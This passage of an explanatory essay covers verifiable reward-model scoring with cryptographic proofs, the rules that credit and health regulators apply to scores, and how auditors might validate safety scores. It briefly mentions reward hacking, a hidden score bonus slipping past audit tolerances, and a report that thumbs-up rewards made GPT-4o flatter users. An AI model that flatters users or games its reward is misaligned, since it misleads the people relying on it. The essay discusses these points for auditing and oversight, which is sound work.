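1. Before scoring anything, the provider publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Finding different weights that fit the same code is computationally infeasible.
2. Each request gets an identifier calculated from the prompt, the response, the requester and a number used only once.
3. The provider computes the score, records every operation and attaches a proof that each one is correct. To prove a matrix multiplication, it converts the matrices into polynomials and shows that the claimed product holds at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false product almost certainly fails.
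4. Further proofs tie the weights in those operations to the published commitment.

An auditor can check the resulting file without rerunning the model or seeing its weights in full. Liao and colleagues tried 13 kinds of tampering, including swapped weights and replayed requests, in each of three settings, and the check caught all of them. They also tested a more general proof of computation on two small models. It accepted six kinds of substitution because it verified only that a calculation had been done correctly, not whose request or which model the calculation belonged to.

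Producing one proof took 206 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, on a machine with one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, proving every score in the medical training run with 153,600 scored attempts would take about a year. An auditor could instead ask for proofs of 300 scores, chosen at random after the developer has fixed the log. If 1% of the scores in the log were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The 300 proofs would take about 17 hours to produce and less than half an hour to check.

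The proofs cover only a version of the model that uses whole numbers in place of the usual decimals, and the two versions don't always agree. Across 12 settings, each with 200 pairs of responses, they ranked 93.5% to 99% of pairs the same way. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 512 tokens, their scores differed by 0.94 points on average. If a developer trained a policy on the ordinary version, an auditor comparing logged scores with proven ones would have to tolerate differences of that size, so a hidden bonus of 0.5 points could pass unnoticed in any single score. Training on the whole-number version would avoid this problem.

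The proofs also start after the text has been converted into numbers, so they don't establish that those numbers came from the stated prompt and response. They cover only models that compute a single score from the last token. A version for ArmoRM would have to include the component layer, the verbosity correction and the gate, which uses the hidden state from an earlier point. These parts are small compared with the language model, so the extra computation might be modest. The benefit could be considerable, because an auditor could then trust the displayed component scores without having the model's weights.

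None of this establishes what a score means. In the medical example, the proof for the dangerous dose would pass, because 0.80 is the committed model's safety score. Liao and colleagues say that their system doesn't certify a reward model as fair, unbiased or robust to reward hacking.

### What credit and health authorities ask for

Lenders and hospitals have used scores for much longer than AI developers have used reward models, and the rules for those scores have usually covered more than the formula. Several of the American rules have weakened in 2026.

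Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation in April 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

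A policy that looks neutral can harm a protected group even when every rejected applicant gets an accurate reason for the rejection. This harm is called disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, argues that the amendments to Regulation B severely weaken the CFPB's fair-lending enforcement.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex mathematical formula would not satisfy that right, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court,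 which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling concerns decisions about people, and a reward model scores text, so the ruling probably doesn't entitle chatbot users to an explanation of the reward. Its reasoning still applies to the hypothetical medical assistant. The formula "0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × safety" explains less than showing how edits to the response change its score. For example, deleting the warning might lower the safety score by 0.15, while correcting the dose might raise it by only 0.05. The court's treatment of trade secrets is also a useful precedent for giving an auditor access that the public doesn't have.

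American bank supervisors have concentrated on testing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies jointly issued in April 2026, says that validation includes reviewing a model's design and comparing its outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The design review need not involve understanding a model's theory, since the guidance allows that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

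The guidance accepts that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method behind a model it sells to a bank. The bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and monitor whether its predictions come true.

The guidance has little force. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. The bulletin also withdraws the 2011 guidance on model risk and a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for comments. A reward model generates no text, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover it, but a bank that buys a chatbot is unlikely to see the chatbot's reward model anyway.

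The health rule came closest to requiring the records an auditor would want. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, few of which an auditor could work out from a formula. They include who funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data.

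That requirement is about to end. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying software and dropping the requirement to provide facts about predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops that requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

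Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators were responsible for the safety of algorithms. Most public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee these tools. Both claims about who read the information can be true. Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the records were useless, because an auditor needs records that clinicians would never open during care. Hospitals can still ask for these records in their contracts, and a company that buys scores from a reward model could do the same.

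### What could replace a repaid loan?

A bank can manage without the formula behind a vendor's credit score partly because it can check the scores against whether borrowers later repay or default. Lenders see these outcomes only for the applicants they accept, but a default doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the score. There is no similar later event against which to check a response's safety score of 0.80.

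A reward model predicts which response a labeller will choose, so an auditor can compare its predictions with new choices. But those choices are the same kind of judgement the model learned from, so they may share the same errors. If labellers find boilerplate warnings reassuring, the model could predict their choices perfectly and still reward dangerous advice that includes them.

One substitute is a slower judgement by better-informed people. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials, which makes such a check especially important. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Outsiders could calculate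 this figure only because the government kept records of both decisions and a digital rights group obtained them through a lawsuit. The figure compares two judgements, though, and doesn't show whether the treatments helped.

An auditor of a reward model could ask doctors to rejudge answers that labellers judged in two minutes each, giving the doctors an hour and a reference library for each answer. If the safety score agrees with the labellers but not with the doctors, it has learned to predict the labellers' quick judgments.

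Some qualities also depend partly on facts that an auditor can check. An auditor could take 500 questions about doses, look up the correct doses in a standard reference and count how often the safety component scores the correct answer above a dangerous one. A program can test code in a similar way. These checks come closest to checking whether a loan was repaid, because the answer doesn't depend on taste. But the dose check covers only part of what "safety" means. A component could score every dose question correctly and still miss advice that discourages a suicidal user from seeking help.

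The remaining option is to follow up with users. Their immediate reactions are risky evidence, since OpenAI believes that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter people. Asking users a week later whether the advice worked would be better, though many wouldn't reply, and those who did might not be representative. Serious harm is also rare, so measuring it takes a very large trial. If one user in 10,000 came to harm with one policy and half as many with another, a randomised comparison would need about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To attribute that difference to the safety component, the developer would also have to train the two policies on rewards that differed only in that component.
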